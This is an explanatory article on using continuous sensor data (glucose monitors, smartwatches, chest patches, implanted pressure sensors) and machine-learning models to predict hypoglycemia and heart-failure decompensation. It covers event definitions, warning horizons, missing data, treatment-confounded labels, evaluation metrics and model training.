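# Predicting deterioration in diabetes and heart disease from continuous sensor data, and checking that the predictions are safe to act on

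## What the sensors measure and what counts as deterioration

In diabetes, the body fails to keep glucose, the sugar in the blood, within a safe range. In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood for the body's needs, or pumps enough only at abnormally high pressure. More than 64 million people have heart failure, according to Devin, Powell and colleagues (2025) in *Non-Invasive Wearable Technology to Predict Heart Failure Decompensation*. People with either condition mostly manage it at home and can get dangerously worse between clinic visits. Sensors that they wear, stand on or carry inside the body take measurements in the meantime. Machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past examples instead of following hand-written rules, use these measurements to estimate who is about to deteriorate.

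### How fast things go wrong

Low glucose, or hypoglycemia, is mostly a side effect of treatment. In type 1 diabetes the body has stopped making insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so people inject it or wear a pump. Too much insulin for a meal, a missed meal or a long walk can then push glucose below 70 mg/dL (3.9 mmol/L), the usual threshold for hypoglycemia. Below 54 mg/dL (3.0 mmol/L) the brain starts to run short of fuel, and clinicians treat the episode as serious. Hospitals apply these thresholds unevenly. *Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* reports the glucose limits at which staff at 73 hospitals had to alert a doctor about an adult patient. The low limit was below 54 mg/dL at 51 of the hospitals and 70 mg/dL at only one.

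Glucose can fall quickly. *What is the difference between the Urgent Low Soon alert and the Fall Rate?*, a help page from the sensor maker Dexcom, describes an alert for glucose dropping by 2 or 3 mg/dL each minute. At 2 mg/dL a minute, someone at a comfortable 110 mg/dL reaches 70 in twenty minutes and 54 in twenty-eight. Other falls take hours, often overnight, when the person may sleep through any symptoms. Sugar by mouth treats low glucose fast enough that even fifteen minutes' warning is useful. High glucose (hyperglycemia, above 180 mg/dL) usually causes harm more slowly.

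Heart failure worsens over days to weeks. When the heart's output drops, less blood reaches the kidneys, and the body responds by retaining salt and water. The extra fluid collects in the lungs and legs, a buildup called congestion. Decompensation is the point at which the worsening needs urgent treatment, typically with diuretics, which make the kidneys pass more water. Devin and colleagues report that up to one in ten patients admitted for decompensation die in hospital, and nearly a quarter of those discharged are readmitted within 30 days.

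Congestion in heart failure develops in a rough order: pressure rises on the left side of the heart, then water accumulates in the lungs, and only then do weight gain and breathlessness appear (Spanos, Raptis and colleagues, 2026, *Imaging- and Device-Based Congestion Assessment to Guide Chronic Heart Failure Management*). Bayes-Genis, Pagnesi and colleagues (2025), in *Remote pulmonary artery pressure-guided management of patients with heart failure*, place the rise in pressure several days to weeks before symptoms. *Noninvasive Bioimpedance Methods From the Viewpoint of Remote Monitoring in Heart Failure* gives 10 to 20 days between the start of fluid overload and admission. Devin and colleagues cite an average of 3 to 7 days between the start of symptoms and admission, but also a finding from a different study that nearly half of patients had had symptoms for more than 15 days. These two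 figures do not fit together well, probably because the start of a gradual change is hard to date.

### What each sensor measures

Few of these sensors measure what a clinician wants to know. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research* (Lepley, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain from sensor to signal to algorithm to the bodily state of interest, and then to a decision, and error can enter at every link.

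A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) sits on the upper arm or abdomen with its sensing tip under the skin. An enzyme on the tip reacts with glucose in the interstitial fluid, the fluid between the cells, producing an electrical signal that software converts into a glucose reading every few minutes. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Metabolic Phenotyping and Precision Nutrition* (Colobatiu, Mihaiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average error of about 10% against a reference measurement is considered accurate enough to do without routine finger-prick checks.

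Glucose in the fluid under the skin lags behind glucose in the blood because it takes time to seep across, and the sensor's chemistry and smoothing software add further delay. Colobatiu and colleagues put the lag at 5 to 15 minutes. *Myths and methodologies* gives an average of 5 to 6 minutes in healthy adults and as little as 2 minutes for newer sensor models. The lag hardly matters while glucose is steady, but if blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the sensor runs ten minutes behind, the display still shows about 85 mg/dL when the blood reaches 65. In *A Comparison of the Interstitial and Blood Glucose Responses*, a randomised trial of sugary drinks, CGM readings were less accurate when glucose was falling and when it was low.

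The optical sensor on the back of a smartwatch shines light into the skin and measures how much is reflected, which changes as each pulse fills the small blood vessels. Heart rate can be calculated fairly directly from this signal. Blood oxygen, blood pressure, sleep stages and "recovery" scores require much more inference, and the software that produces them is mostly proprietary. Tudor, Tupu and colleagues (2026), in *Wearable Devices in Cardiovascular Care*, put the error in heart rate at 2 to 5 beats per minute at rest, and larger during exercise, in irregular rhythms and on darker skin. Devin and colleagues cite a study of wearable defibrillators in which a rise of more than 5 beats per minute in night-time resting heart rate was associated with more than double the risk of cardiovascular admission and death. The error can therefore be about as large as the change worth detecting, though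 averaging over a whole night removes much of the random error.

Accelerometers in watches, belts and patches measure changes in movement along one or more axes. Software turns these into steps, sitting time and intensity of activity. Activity is only a loose indicator of heart failure, since a person may walk less because of breathlessness, a bad knee, depression or bad weather, and wrist devices can count arm movements as steps. The differences can still be large. Devin and colleagues describe patients who, 10 to 14 days after admission for decompensation, spent 9% of their waking time doing anything more than sitting or lying, compared with 27% for people with stable heart failure. Because those patients were measured after admission, the comparison provides little evidence about activity in the week before decompensation.

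A chest patch uses electrodes to record the heart's electrical activity as an electrocardiogram (ECG), so it times each beat directly rather than from a pulse at the wrist. Some patches also measure impedance, the chest's resistance to a tiny electric current. Water conducts better than air, so the resistance falls as the lungs take on fluid.

Home scales measure weight accurately, but weight is a poor measure of fluid. According to *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, weight rises gradually over the month before a heart-failure admission and keeps rising in the final week, so the trend is far more informative than any single reading. Some patients never gain weight before admission. *Influential Factors in Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure Patients* describes a comparison in 45 patients in which a European guideline's weight-gain rule detected 43.9%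 of heart-failure events, while a drop in impedance inside the chest detected 83.3%.

Implanted monitors take measurements closer to the heart. Some pacemakers and defibrillators measure impedance between the lead in the heart and the device's case, and loop recorders under the skin log the heart's rhythm for up to three years. A pressure sensor in the pulmonary artery, the vessel that runs from the heart to the lungs, detects the early part of the sequence that Spanos and colleagues describe. An older study, *Transition from chronic compensated to acute decompensated heart failure* (2008), followed 274 patients with implanted pressure monitors. Among those who decompensated, the estimated pressure rose from 17 to 22 mmHg in patients whose hearts emptied normally and from 21 to 24 mmHg in patients whose hearts did not. The patients who stayed stable showed no significant change as a group.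 Both rises are smaller than the usual spread between patients (a standard deviation of 7 to 9 mmHg), so a pressure of 22 mmHg can be a warning in one person and normal in another. This is the reason to compare new readings with a personal baseline, the patient's own usual values.

### Detecting a low and forecasting one

Detection identifies what is happening now, while prediction estimates what will happen within a stated time. Dexcom's G7 glucose sensor does both. According to its user guide, the Low alert sounds when the reading drops below a level the user has set, and the Urgent Low Soon alert sounds when the software calculates that glucose will be at 55 mg/dL within 20 minutes, "even if your current glucose is fine".

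If the Low alert is wrong, the sensor is wrong. The forecast can also be wrong because circumstances change after it is made, for example when the user feels shaky and drinks some juice, which prevents the low. The sensor's lag also affects the forecast. The 20 minutes it gives is the time until the sensor reads 55, and with a ten-minute lag, blood glucose reaches 55 ten minutes before the sensor does.

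Cinar, Onwuchekwa and Maleshkova (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Hypoglycemia Classification Across Multiple Prediction Horizons*, put numbers on the difference. They trained models on about eight weeks of data from each of 12 people with type 1 diabetes, and had the models sort each moment by the time left until the next low. Versions tuned to the individual recognised 98% of the moments when glucose was already low, 72% of those 5 to 15 minutes before a low, and 50% of those 15 to 30 minutes before. The 98% is not much of an achievement, because the definition of "already low" rests on the latest glucose reading, which is part of the model's input. The other two figures are the real test. (They are also slightly harsh, since a moment that the model put in the neighbouring time band counts as a miss.)

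Heart-failure research more often blurs the distinction between detecting deterioration and predicting it. Devin and colleagues describe an algorithm that used heart sounds to tell decompensated patients from stable ones with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for cardiologists. Because the first group had already decompensated, the result doesn't show whether heart sounds change early enough to give a warning. Testing that would require recordings from the days before decompensation.

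### How to score a warning

A forecast's prediction horizon is how far ahead the model predicts. For Urgent Low Soon, it is 20 minutes. Lead time is how much warning the user actually gets. If the alert sounds at 2:00 and glucose reaches 55 mg/dL at 2:12, the lead time is 12 minutes.

To illustrate the other measures, suppose a clinic follows 100 heart-failure patients for ten weeks and uses a model at the start of each week to decide whether to flag each patient. Of the 1,000 patient-weeks, 20 end in decompensation.

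| | Decompensation that week | No decompensation |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 15 | 147 |
| No alert | 5 | 833 |

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the model warned of, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Specificity is the share of event-free periods in which it gave no alert, here 833 of 980, or 85%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that an event follows, here 15 of 162, or about 9%. A nurse who phones every flagged patient therefore makes roughly eleven calls for each real decompensation. PPV is low because it depends on the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the monitored group, and decompensation is rare in any given week. LINK-HF, a chest-patch study that Devin and colleagues review, reported similar sensitivity (76–88%) and specificity (85%), with a median lead time of 6.5 days.

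Most models produce a risk score, and someone then chooses the cut-off at which an alert goes out. A lower cut-off catches more events but raises more false alarms. AUROC measures how well the scores rank weeks by risk, whatever the cut-off. An AUROC of 0.80 means that if we pick one week that ended in decompensation and one that did not, the model scores the first higher in 80 of 100 such pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Devin and colleagues cite a model that predicted decompensation from the daily rhythm of heart rate, measured at the wrist, with an AUROC of about 0.74.

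How useful an AUROC is depends on which two groups are being compared. In a pilot study from the same review, a wrist sensor distinguished people with one common form of heart failure from people without heart failure with an AUROC of 0.92. But its readings did not differ significantly between patients in acute decompensation and stable patients, which is the comparison a warning system needs.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the predicted events occur. If a model gives each of 200 patient-weeks a 10% risk of decompensation, about 20 should end in decompensation. If only 5 do, the model overstates the risk fourfold. AUROC doesn't measure this error because it depends only on how the scores are ranked, and dividing every score by four doesn't change the ranking.

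### When a prediction is safe to act on

A model can score well on all of these and still be a poor guide to what to do for a particular patient at a given moment. A prediction is safe to act on only if it is accurate for that patient and device, and the resulting action does more good than harm.

Some drugs and supplements can distort a glucose sensor's readings. Colobatiu and colleagues report that hydroxyurea, a drug for sickle cell disease and some blood cancers, makes Dexcom's sensors read falsely high, and the company advises people who take it not to base treatment decisions on the readings. The competing FreeStyle Libre uses different chemistry that largely avoids this problem, but high doses of vitamin C can make its readings inaccurate. A forecasting model that works well for people who don't take hydroxyurea could therefore miss low glucose in someone who does.

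Differences between patients can also create a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on, which is called distribution shift. *A Word of Caution* (2025) is a retrospective study by German cardiologists of 41 people with pulmonary artery pressure sensors. Before admissions in which fluid had backed up into the lungs alone, diastolic pressure rose by about 0.035 mmHg a day, or roughly 1 mmHg over a month. It rose more than three times as fast before admissions in which fluid had collected in both the lungs and the rest of the body. It did not change significantly before the nine admissions in which the right side of the heart had failed and fluid had gone to the legs and belly. Nine admissions is a small sample, and the team grouped the admissions after the fact, but a patient with this kind of heart failure could decompensate without an alert despite having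 a well-tested pressure sensor.

Acting on a wrong prediction can cause harm. Somebody who eats because of a false forecast of low glucose ends up with high glucose, and a patient who takes an extra diuretic after a false alert may lose fluid that the body needed. Tudor and colleagues therefore consider separately whether a device measures its signal accurately, whether the signal is associated with a health outcome, and whether acting on the signal improves outcomes beyond usual care. None of these guarantees the next. They judge that only a minority of wearable measures have evidence that goes beyond accuracy. They find limited evidence that acting on the combined scores that warn of decompensation helps, and they attribute part of the benefit seen so far to the organised care around the device.

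## Defining the event, the warning time and the usable data

A prediction model learns from examples, each of which pairs the sensor readings up to some moment with a label, usually 1 if the event followed and 0 if it did not. To build these examples from months of raw readings and a list of event dates, researchers decide what counts as the event, how far ahead to look, how much of the past to include and which days to exclude. Because of these choices, two teams can build models that predict different things from the same recordings.

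### What counts as a low

Moving the glucose cut-off from 70 to 54 mg/dL makes the event more serious and much rarer. In *Exploring the impact of different definitions of level 1 and level 2*, Koutroukas, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied 599 people with insulin-treated diabetes who wore a sensor for ten weeks, and found about 5.1 episodes a week below 70 and 1.4 below 54. A model trained on the 54 cut-off therefore has roughly a quarter as many events to learn from, while a model trained on the 70 cut-off learns mostly from mild episodes.

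Those counts include only episodes in which glucose stayed below the cut-off for at least 15 minutes. Raising the minimum to 20 minutes lowers the weekly figures to 4.3 and 1.1. Expert groups have also disagreed about whether a reading of exactly 70 counts as low, but that choice made no significant difference.

When a sensor reports every five minutes, a low lasting "15 minutes" can mean either three or four readings. *Glycemic Variability and Fluctuations in Cognitive Status*, a study of thinking speed and glucose, required two low readings at least 15 minutes apart with nothing higher between them, which means four low readings in a row. Dave, Erraguntla and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia*, required three. A definition also needs to state when an episode ends. If glucose reads 68, 69, 71, 69, 68, that is one low or two, depending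 on whether a single reading of 71 ends the episode. The usual rule is 15 minutes back above the cut-off, but several published definitions have no rule for when an episode ends.

The choice of which lows to count affects the share of alerts that are false. Dave and colleagues had data from 110 children and young people with type 1 diabetes, who had 6,010 lows between them. By their table of durations, 23% of the lows ended within 15 minutes (their text has 77%, apparently with the two groups swapped). When a model tried to predict every low, 85% of its alerts were false. When they counted only lows of 15 minutes or more, the false share fell to between 22% and 30%.

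I would not credit the definition with all of that improvement, because brief lows were a minority and the method also mattered. On the same new labels, one technique caught 39% of the sustained lows in new patients and another caught 99%. The new definition also counts alerts for real but brief lows as false, and these made up 3,196 of the 6,932 false alerts in one version of the better model.

The unit of prediction can be a whole night instead of an episode. *Bedtime prediction of nocturnal hypoglycemia in insulin treated type 2 diabetes patients* (2024) describes a model that makes one forecast each evening. A night counts as positive if glucose stays below 54 mg/dL for 15 consecutive minutes. Only 60 of the 496 day-and-night periods in the data were positive. The forecast can prompt someone to have a snack before bed, but it doesn't predict when during the night the low will come.

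### What counts as worsening heart failure

Glucose events come from the sensor's own readings, while heart-failure events mostly come from decisions by doctors or nurses. Heart-failure labels therefore depend on how the health system works as well as on the patient's disease.

Hospital admission is the traditional choice of event to predict. *Definitions of clinical study outcome measures for cardiovascular diseases*, a set of European standard definitions, requires an unplanned stay with heart failure as the main diagnosis, lasting more than 24 hours or running past midnight. Admissions are easy to find in records, but they also depend on beds, insurance, distance and local habit, so a patient who worsens at home and cannot get to a hospital is labelled as having had no event. In *Worsening heart failure is not a single endpoint*, Yuji and Yuji (2026) report 3.8 first heart-failure admissions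 for every death in high-income countries and 1.1 in poorer ones, where patients reach hospital late or never.

A wider definition adds urgent visits and intravenous diuretics, which doctors give when tablets no longer clear the fluid. MultiSENSE, a study of implanted devices, counted admissions plus unscheduled visits with intravenous treatment (*Artificial intelligence and digital health for volume maintenance in hemodialysis patients*). Also counting any increase in diuretic tablets adds many more events. In the drug trial DELIVER, this raised the number of first events from 1,122 to 1,731 (Fernández-Cisnal, Miñana and colleagues, 2026, *Worsening heart failure–based hierarchical endpoints beyond HF hospitalization*).

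Urgent visits and increases in tablets are milder events than admissions, but they are still followed by a higher death rate. In DELIVER, there were 35 deaths per 100 patient-years after an admission, 10 after an urgent visit, 10 after an increase in tablets, and 4 among patients who had none of these events. Tablet increases are counted only if they are recorded and researchers look for them, so a clinic that documents carefully will seem to have sicker patients.

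A fall in fitness is an event that doesn't depend on clinicians' decisions. The usual measure is peak oxygen uptake, the most oxygen a person can use during hard exercise, which normally requires a laboratory test. In TRUE-HF, a Canadian study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, researchers trained a model to estimate it every day from Apple Watch data. Each 10% drop in the estimate was associated with a 3.62 times higher risk of an admission, unscheduled visit or intravenous diuretic, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Daily estimates provide far more training data than a handful of admissions. But influenza or a sore hip can also reduce fitness, so a model trained only to predict the drop would give warnings in those cases too.

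### How far ahead to look

The prediction horizon has to leave enough time for the response to work. For low glucose, the response is to eat or to stop an insulin pump. Both act slowly, because carbohydrate takes time to absorb and, as *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) points out, stopping the pump does nothing about insulin already under the skin. Researchers often use a 30-minute horizon, which *A machine-learning approach to predict postprandial hypoglycemia* defends as long enough to take carbohydrate and short enough to keep the forecast reasonably accurate.

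Lengthening the prediction horizon doesn't lengthen the warning by the same amount. When Dave and colleagues doubled the horizon from 30 to 60 minutes, the average warning rose from 19 minutes to 25. The model in *Hypoglycemia event prediction from CGM using ensemble learning* could warn up to 40 minutes ahead but averaged 17.5. Many lows show no sign in the data an hour earlier because their cause, such as a run, hasn't happened yet.

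In heart failure the horizon is days or weeks, and its upper limit is how early the signal changes before an event. Ivezić, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Hospital Visit Risk in Heart Failure Using Wearable-Derived Data*, gave 249 patients a Fitbit for 180 days and found that resting heart rate rose in the three days before an emergency visit or admission. If we train a model on resting heart rate alone with a 14-day horizon, each event produces 14 daily rows labelled 1, and in 11 of them the heart rate has not yet risen. Those 11 rows make it harder for the model to learn the rise in the other three.

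Other signals may start earlier. UHN, the hospital network behind TRUE-HF, reports in *Smartwatches for Heart Health* that a drop in fitness typically comes about a week before the event, or about 21 days before it with a modified version of the model.

Accurate visit dates matter as much as the sensor signals. Most of the visit dates in the Fitbit study came from a questionnaire that patients answered from memory at the end. A three-day error could move the whole rise outside the period the researchers searched.

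### The window and the personal baseline

The window is the stretch of past data that goes into one row. Researchers usually reduce it to features, such as the latest value, the average and the trend. The bedtime model divides the previous 24 hours into last night, morning, day and evening and computes 72 candidate features. The most useful were the last reading of the evening, the evening average, and how the day's peak compared with previous days.

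Heart rate needs comparing with the personal baseline. The usual way is a z-score, which measures how far a reading lies from the patient's own average in units of that patient's usual variation:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the new reading, m is the mean of the patient's baseline readings and s is their standard deviation. Suppose a patient's resting heart rate over seven nights was 61, 63, 60, 62, 64, 61 and 63. The mean is 62 and the standard deviation is about 1.4. A reading of 66 tonight gives z = (66 − 62) / 1.4, or about 2.8, well outside this patient's normal range. For a patient with a mean of 74 and a standard deviation of 5, the same reading gives z = −1.6.

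The baseline must come only from earlier days, because a real alert system will not have data from later ones. Ivezić and colleagues used a rolling mean and standard deviation, starting with the first three readings and updating with each new one. A rolling baseline can mask slow deterioration. If the first patient's heart rate settles at about 66 for a week, a seven-day baseline catches up and z returns to roughly zero, although the patient is no better. A longer baseline, or one fixed during a stable period, avoids this. But the period chosen may not be stable. LINK-HF, the chest-patch study, took its baseline from the first 72 hours after discharge, when patients may still be recovering.

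Normalizing also discards the patient's usual level, because a z-score keeps only the change. In the Fitbit study, patients who walked less in their first two weeks were more likely to have a hospital visit later, and average steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.67. Average resting heart rate gave 0.44, no better than guessing, but changes in heart rate were informative. So it makes sense to include both the level and the z-score.

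### Gaps in the record

People take sensors off to shower, forget to charge them, and stop using them when they feel ill. Because these gaps are often related to health, excluding periods with missing data can bias the results as well as shrink the sample.

Haynes, Tancredi and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Adherence to Weight Telemonitoring With Health Care Use and Death*, studied 538 heart-failure patients who were meant to send their weight every day and did so on 53% of days. When they compared different weeks for the same patient, each extra day of sending a weight was associated with 11% fewer admissions and 19% fewer deaths the following week. Weighing itself is unlikely to prevent that many deaths. Haynes and colleagues suggest that someone who stops weighing may also have stopped taking tablets or may be too weak to use the scale, and they recommend that alert systems treat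 a drop in use as a warning. *Patterns in the Use of Heart Failure Telemonitoring*, a Dutch study of 150 patients, also found that 23% of those who sent weights irregularly had been in hospital for heart failure in the previous six months, compared with 8% of those who sent them regularly.

Studies need a rule for when a day has enough data. Braem, Yavuz and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Data Statistics Provide Causal Insights into Data Loss*, followed 77 people with type 2 diabetes who wore a glucose sensor and a Fitbit for two weeks. They kept a Fitbit day only if heart rate was present for 70% of the 24 hours and the step count passed 1,000. They also dropped any recording with more than half its data missing, which removed 4 glucose, 7 heart-rate and 9 step recordings. The heart-rate rule excludes any day when a participant took the watch off for eight hours at night, as they could if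 it was uncomfortable, because that leaves only 67% of the day. The step rule would be a problem in heart failure, where a day with fewer than 1,000 steps may be a sign of deterioration.

Excluding patients or events causes similar problems. TRUE-HF's main analysis excluded anyone who wore the watch for fewer than 10 of the 90 days. LINK-HF omitted five events because of compliance problems, according to *Application of Telemedicine in the Management of Cardiovascular Diseases*. LINK-HF's reported sensitivity therefore describes patients who were using the patch properly. A clinic would also count it as a missed event if a patient decompensated while not wearing the patch.

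A better approach is to keep the gap and mark it. *GlucoFM* (Li, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) divides each day of glucose data into 288 five-minute slots and adds a mask, a second row of ones and zeros that records which slots hold real measurements. It fills the empty slots with placeholder values, and the mask keeps the model from treating these as readings. For a watch, a count of hours worn gives some of the same information.

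The mask can mislead a model if the device causes the gaps. In Braem and colleagues' study, glucose data went missing mostly around midnight, because the sensor stored only eight hours of data and people couldn't scan it while asleep. Step counts went missing on days 6 and 7, when the tracker's memory was full. A model could learn either pattern, but neither would apply to a device that uploads automatically.

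### When treatment changes the label

Suppose a woman's sensor reads 95 mg/dL and is falling by 2 a minute. Left alone, she would reach 70 in about 12 minutes. She drinks some juice and her glucose levels off at 78. The row built from that moment has a label of 0, and any alert that sounded then goes into the record as a false alarm. With enough rows like this, a model learns that steep falls tend to stop by themselves. The more careful the patients, the worse the lesson. (Once alerts are in use they prompt even more of these corrections, which a later section takes up.)

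Kriventsov, Lindsey and Hayeri (2020), in *The Diabits App for Smartphone-Assisted Predictive Monitoring of Glycemia*, met this problem in their app, whose users often don't log what they eat. They feared that a user would see a forecast of recovery and skip the snack that the forecast depended on. So when glucose is heading out of range and there is no sign of a recent meal or dose, the app blends its forecast with a straight-line extension of the latest readings. This increases the measured error, because the app no longer tries to predict what will happen. A ranking by accuracy would therefore favour the unadjusted version, which they considered less useful to patients. They switched the adjustment off when they compared their accuracy with that of other published models.

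*Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) treats the problem more generally, separating four risks that a model might be estimating. Suppose 100 heart-failure patients are followed for a month. In the first days, nurses raise the diuretic dose of the 20 who look worst. Without the extra dose, 10 of those 20 would have been admitted to hospital, and with it 4 are. Of the other 80, 8 are admitted. In the formulas, T is the time to admission, V the time to the extra dose, and h the prediction horizon.

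| What the model estimates | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Admission, whatever treatment follows | P(T ≤ h) | 12% |
| Admission or extra treatment | P(min(T, V) ≤ h) | 28% |
| Admission before any extra treatment | P(T ≤ h and T < V) | 8% |
| Admission if nobody had extra treatment | P(T without treatment ≤ h) | 18% |

A nurse deciding whether to raise a dose needs the last figure, 18%. The 12% is the risk if nurses step in as they did before, so a nurse who reads it as the risk of doing nothing will treat too few people. Unfortunately, the 18% is the only one of the four figures that nobody can observe.

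Researchers usually estimate the risk without treatment by censoring, which means they stop following each patient when treatment starts. Without adjustment, this leaves 8 admissions among 80 patients, or 10%, which is too low because the nurses chose the sickest patients for treatment. Adjusting for this selection works only if the data include everything that influenced the nurses' choices, so that similar untreated patients can stand in for the treated ones. If a nurse raised the dose because the patient sounded breathless on the phone, the sensor data don't include that reason.

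Counting treatment as an event is easier and keeps near misses in the data. But the model then also gives high scores to people whom doctors already tend to treat, whether or not they were in imminent danger. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* describes this problem in Covid-19 models.

The remaining option is to model the treatment by giving the model the doses as inputs and predicting what would happen with and without them. A model can forecast well and still get the effect of insulin backwards if it learns from data in which the dose depends on glucose. In simulated patients, *From Prediction to Practice* found that higher insulin doses were followed by higher glucose (a correlation of about 0.45), because the controller gives more insulin when glucose is high. When the simulator changed only the dose, the correlation was about −0.9. Real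 records contain few clean experiments that would correct this error. In *SSMCGM-Stream* (2026), insulin doses taken away from meals made up only about a third of cases, and the model's predicted glucose response to insulin began with a rise.

### From a week of readings to training rows

A patient with heart failure has averaged a resting heart rate of 62 beats per minute over the past month, with a standard deviation of 2. At the end of each day we make one row of data, with a window of the last three days and a horizon of the next three. On Friday she feels tired and wears the watch for only six hours, so that day has no usable reading. On Sunday she phones the clinic, breathless, and a nurse doubles her diuretic dose, after which she recovers at home.

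| Row | Heart rate | z | Mean z over window | Days with data | Label: admission only | Label: treatment counts | Label: censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon | 62 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tue | 63 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wed | 64 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thu | 66 | 2.0 | 1.17 | 3 | 0 | 1 | unknown |
| Fri | none | none | 1.50 | 2 | 0 | 1 | unknown |
| Sat | 67 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2 | 0 | 1 | unknown |

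(The weekend before, her heart rate was 62 on both days. Sunday gets no row because treatment has started.)

Suppose a patient's readings rise for three days, more steeply than at any other time that month, and the patient is treated but not admitted. If the event is defined as admission, the model learns from those days that such a rise is harmless. If treatment counts as an event, the same days become the only examples of danger in that patient's data. Censoring discards those days and leaves only a quiet week.

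A common cleaning step deletes every row whose window has a gap. Here it keeps all three quiet rows but removes Friday and Saturday, two of the three rows from before she got worse. The six rows also share days, so they are not independent examples, and a fair test has to put them all in the training data or all in the test data.

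## Training models to forecast low and high glucose

Researchers train glucose models either to forecast readings or to classify whether a low is coming. A forecasting model predicts each future reading, producing a curve that covers the next half hour or two hours. A classification model gives only the probability that a low will occur within a set period, called the horizon. Both can learn from the same rows of data, but they use different loss functions, the formulas that score a model's mistakes during training. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make the loss as small as possible, so the model learns to avoid the mistakes that the loss function penalizes most.

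### Two jobs and their loss functions

Forecasting models usually minimise the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and actual readings. Papers then report its square root, the root-mean-square error (RMSE), because that is back in mg/dL:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² ]

Here y is the actual reading, ŷ is the forecast and N is the number of forecasts. If four forecasts miss by 5, 5, 10 and 30 mg/dL, the average miss is 12.5 mg/dL, but the RMSE is 16.2 mg/dL because the 30 mg/dL miss accounts for most of the squared error.

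A classification model gives a probability p that a low will follow, and y is the label, 1 or 0. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −[ y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p) ]

If a low did follow, the loss is 0.11 for a model that gave it a 90% probability and 3.0 for a model that gave it 5%. The formula extends to more than two outcomes. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models for Nocturnal High- and Low-Glucose Prediction* sorts night-time glucose into below, within and above the range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, so one model covers both highs and lows.

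A forecast of the glucose curve is more flexible, because the user can move the alert threshold from 70 to 80 mg/dL without retraining the model. A classifier works for only one definition of the event, but it is trained directly to predict whether that event will happen, which is what an alert needs.

### Why a small average error can hide missed lows

Low glucose readings are rare, so they barely affect a model's average error. In OhioT1DM, the public dataset of 12 people that Cinar and colleagues used, one participant had 137 low readings out of 14,815, less than 1%. Suppose a model is off by 40 mg/dL on the 1% of readings that are low and by 15 mg/dL on the rest. Its RMSE is 15.5 mg/dL. Cutting the error on low readings from 40 to 15 would lower the RMSE by about 0.5, while cutting the error on the other readings from 15 to 14 would lower it by about 1.

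Rarity is only part of the problem. When the future is uncertain, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose glucose has a 30% chance of reaching 60 in half an hour and a 70% chance of reaching 110, depending on whether the person has just eaten. The average is 95, so a well-trained model forecasts 95 and no alert sounds. A forecast of 60 would trigger a useful warning, but its expected RMSE is about 42, compared with about 23 for a forecast of 95. Training therefore pushes the model toward a middle value that matches neither outcome.

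RMSE also treats a 20-point miss the same way at every glucose level. Forecasting 85 when glucose will be 65 can leave low glucose untreated, while forecasting 205 instead of 185 changes little. Error grids account for this difference. They plot forecasts against actual values and divide the chart into zones, from A (harmless) to E (likely to cause dangerous treatment). The two measures can rank models differently. In *From Prediction to Practice*, a recurrent network had a lower one-hour RMSE than a model called PatchMLP in one trial's data (27.7 against 28.4), but put more of its forecasts in the risky zones C to E (1.09% against 0.78%). RMSE alone would not show this reversal, though it may be due to chance because the uncertainty ranges overlap.

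The common remedy for classifiers is to weight the loss. Cinar and colleagues multiplied each class's errors by the total number of examples, divided by the product of the number of classes and the number of examples in that class. With two classes and 1% lows, a mistake on a low counts 99 times as much as a mistake on an ordinary moment. The model catches more lows but raises more false alarms. For one participant, the weighted network recognised 61% of the moments 15 to 30 minutes before a low, but only 16% of the moments it put in that time band belonged there.

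Weighting also distorts the probabilities. With those 99-to-1 weights, a moment with a true risk of 10% gets a score of about 92%. The scores still rank moments correctly, so the AUROC looks fine, but they can't be read as risks until the model is recalibrated.

Another approach still forecasts glucose, but as a probability distribution. The model gives a probability for each narrow bin of the glucose range. In the example above, it could put 30% near 60 and 70% near 110. Adding up the probabilities for the bins below 70 gives the risk of a low.

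### From the last reading to pretrained models

The simplest forecast repeats the latest reading. Glucose changes slowly enough that this forecast is hard to beat over a few minutes. But it is useless as a warning system, because it predicts a low only once the latest reading is already low.

A linear model does better by using the direction of travel. It forecasts a weighted sum of past readings, and extending the current slope in a straight line is one special case. With 24 hours of history at five-minute intervals there are 288 readings to weight, and neighbouring readings are almost copies of each other. Ordinary fitting can then give one reading a huge positive weight and the next a huge negative one, which cancel out in the training data and misfire elsewhere. An elastic net prevents this by adding two penalties on the weights b:

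minimise Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ₁ Σ |b| + λ₂ Σ b²

The first penalty drives the weights of unhelpful readings to zero, and the second keeps the remaining weights small and spreads them over neighbouring readings. Researchers choose the two λ values by testing several on held-out data.

A neural network can treat a fall of 2 mg/dL a minute differently after a meal than after a night's fast, whereas a linear model gives the fall the same weight in both cases. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the history one reading at a time and keeps a set of memory values. At each step, gates (multipliers between 0 and 1) control how much of the old memory stays, how much of the new reading enters and how much affects the output. The network can retain information from hours ago this way, though that information has to pass through every step in between.

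Transformers remove that bottleneck. They compute an attention weight for each pair of points in the history, which sets how much one point contributes to the processing of the other, so last night's dinner can influence the forecast directly. PatchTST, a transformer for long series, first groups consecutive readings into patches, which shortens the sequence and lets each element capture the shape of the curve over several readings instead of a single value.

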